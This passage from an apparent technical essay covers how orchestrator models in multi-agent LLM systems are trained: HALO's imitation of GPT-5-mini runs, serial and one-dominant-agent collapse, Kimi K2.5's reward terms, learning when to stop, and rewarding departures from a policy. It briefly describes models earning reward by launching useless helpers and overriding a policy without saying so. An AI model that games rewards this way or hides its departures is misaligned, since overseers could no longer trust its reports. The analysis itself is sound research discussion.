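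*Training the Orchestrator* (Mangannavar, Dugar and colleagues, 2026) describes HALO, which learns to direct 21 specialists that repair formal descriptions of planning problems. A program can check whether the final plan works. Mangannavar and colleagues collected runs directed by GPT-5-mini, kept those that ended in a valid plan, and trained a small model to imitate each choice of specialist. The small model succeeded at least as often as GPT-5-mini, and directing the specialists cost $0.004 per task instead of $0.18.

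The HALO paper describes every step in an accepted run as demonstrably correct, but a valid plan shows only that the run as a whole succeeded. An unnecessary repair partway through would pass the same check, and the small model could learn to copy it. HALO made 40% to 50% fewer language model calls in total. Previously, each step needed a call to GPT-5-mini to choose the specialist and often another to run it. If the total excludes calls to HALO's own small model, replacing GPT-5-mini could explain most of the reduction, even if HALO chose specialists no better.

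### Never delegating, or always choosing the same specialist

A May 2026 survey, *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces*, describes two ways trained central models fail. In *serial collapse*, the model stops delegating and does all the work itself. In *one-dominant-agent collapse*, it sends nearly everything to a single specialist.

The survey's example of the first is Kimi K2.5, a system from the Chinese company Moonshot whose central model can direct up to 100 helpers. Its reward is

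$$r = r_{\text{result}} + \lambda_1 r_{\text{parallel}} + \lambda_2 r_{\text{finish}}.$$

The second term rewards work that runs in parallel, and the third rewards helpers that finish their tasks. Without the second term, a model that is still bad at delegating may get more reward by working alone and never learn to delegate well. If the term stays, the model can get reward for starting helpers that do nothing useful. Moonshot therefore reduces both extra terms to zero during training. Removing them abruptly could bring back serial collapse, and Moonshot hasn't published its schedule for reducing them.

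A central model can start sending everything to one specialist because of a small difference in average quality. Suppose specialist A solves 62% of both programming and maths tasks, while specialist B solves 80% of programming tasks and 40% of maths tasks. If the two kinds of task are equally common, B averages 60%, and a model that learns only from averages will always choose A. Sending the programming tasks to B would raise overall success to 71%, but as the model uses B less, it has fewer chances to learn that B is better at programming. The survey found no general remedy. It gives no rates for either collapse, so it is evidence that these failures can occur, but not of how common they are.

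The survey divides the central model's work into five decisions: when to start a helper, which one to choose, what to communicate, how to combine the results, and when to stop. None of the methods it covers directly trains the model to decide when to stop. Their runs end when an outside check accepts the answer or after a fixed number of steps.

This finding is limited to the survey's 84 selected entries, which include benchmarks and older work, and the survey is not presented as complete. Any reward that penalizes calls also affects stopping indirectly, because ending the run avoids further penalties. CARE-PO uses such a reward for a single model with tools. *E³-Orch*, published four months after the survey, lets its central model decide after each stage whether to continue, but the training directly adjusts only the goals and plans, so the model learns when to stop only as a by-product.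 HALO uses a fixed rule to stop once the plan is valid.

Training the model directly on when to stop would require comparing two versions of the same run, one that stops and one that continues. The reward for continuing would be the difference in result minus a penalty for the extra calls. This could discourage both early stops and needless searches, whereas a penalty on calls alone only pushes the model towards stopping.

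### Rewarding a justified departure

None of these training methods includes an upstream policy, so none rewards the central model for departing from one when it should. Rewarding agreement with the policy would be easy, but it would teach the model to follow the policy even when the policy is wrong. Rewarding only the final result is better, though it can credit a departure for a success that the policy's choice would also have achieved.

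E³-Orch comes closest to a solution. Its training returns to an earlier point in a run, generates a different goal or plan from there, and compares what follows. Engineers could use the same method to run the policy's recommendation and the central model's alternative from the same point. The reward for departing would be

$$\Delta = \bar{R}_{\text{depart}} - \bar{R}_{\text{follow}},$$

where each $\bar{R}$ is the average reward over several continuations. This is the break-even rule applied to a single situation.

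In the earlier calculation for ENWAR's blockage predictor, with both running times counted as penalties, the camera alone scored 0.850 and the camera with LiDAR scored 0.810. Departing from the policy by adding LiDAR would therefore earn −0.040. If a dark image, not quite bad enough to set the camera's flag, lowered the camera-only F1 score to 80% and didn't affect the camera with LiDAR, the camera alone would score 0.687. Adding LiDAR would then earn +0.123.

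The engineers would have to insert some departures from the policy themselves, because a central model that nearly always follows it would make the same choice in every branch, leaving nothing to compare. They would also need a separate reward for acknowledging a departure, since $\Delta$ is the same whether the model overrides the policy openly or ignores it without saying so. Code could check the acknowledgement against the policy's original output but could not verify that the stated reason was the real one.

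### Changing the weights or the prompt

ENWAR's priming changes the prompt without changing the model's weights. A reviewer can point out a specific fault and see the effect in the next response, as happened with the repeated calls. Anyone can read the revised prompt and undo the change. Training, by contrast, needs many automatically scored runs, and its effect is spread across weights that nobody can read in this way.

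Prompts alone did much less than training in Ye and colleagues' tests. Stating a call budget in the prompt of the untrained 9-billion-parameter model slightly increased its calls, from 8.3 to 8.5 per question, and lowered its success rate from 40.2% to 35.4%. The low-effort instruction saved the untrained model few calls and made it less accurate. After training, the model made 4.84 fewer calls with the same instruction and lost only 0.4 points. Training taught the model which calls to drop, which the instruction did not specify.

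These results don't show that priming fails, because a reviewer's feedback and a worked example give a model more guidance than a budget does. A fair test would run the original model, a primed one and a trained one on the same ENWAR scenes and count all three failures for each. The trained model's reward would need to score each failure separately, since a single score for the final answer would again hide most of them.

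For exact repeats and fixed requirements, the checker in code would still be more reliable than either method and use fewer resources. Training is more useful where no simple rule exists, such as in deciding whether another search is worthwhile.
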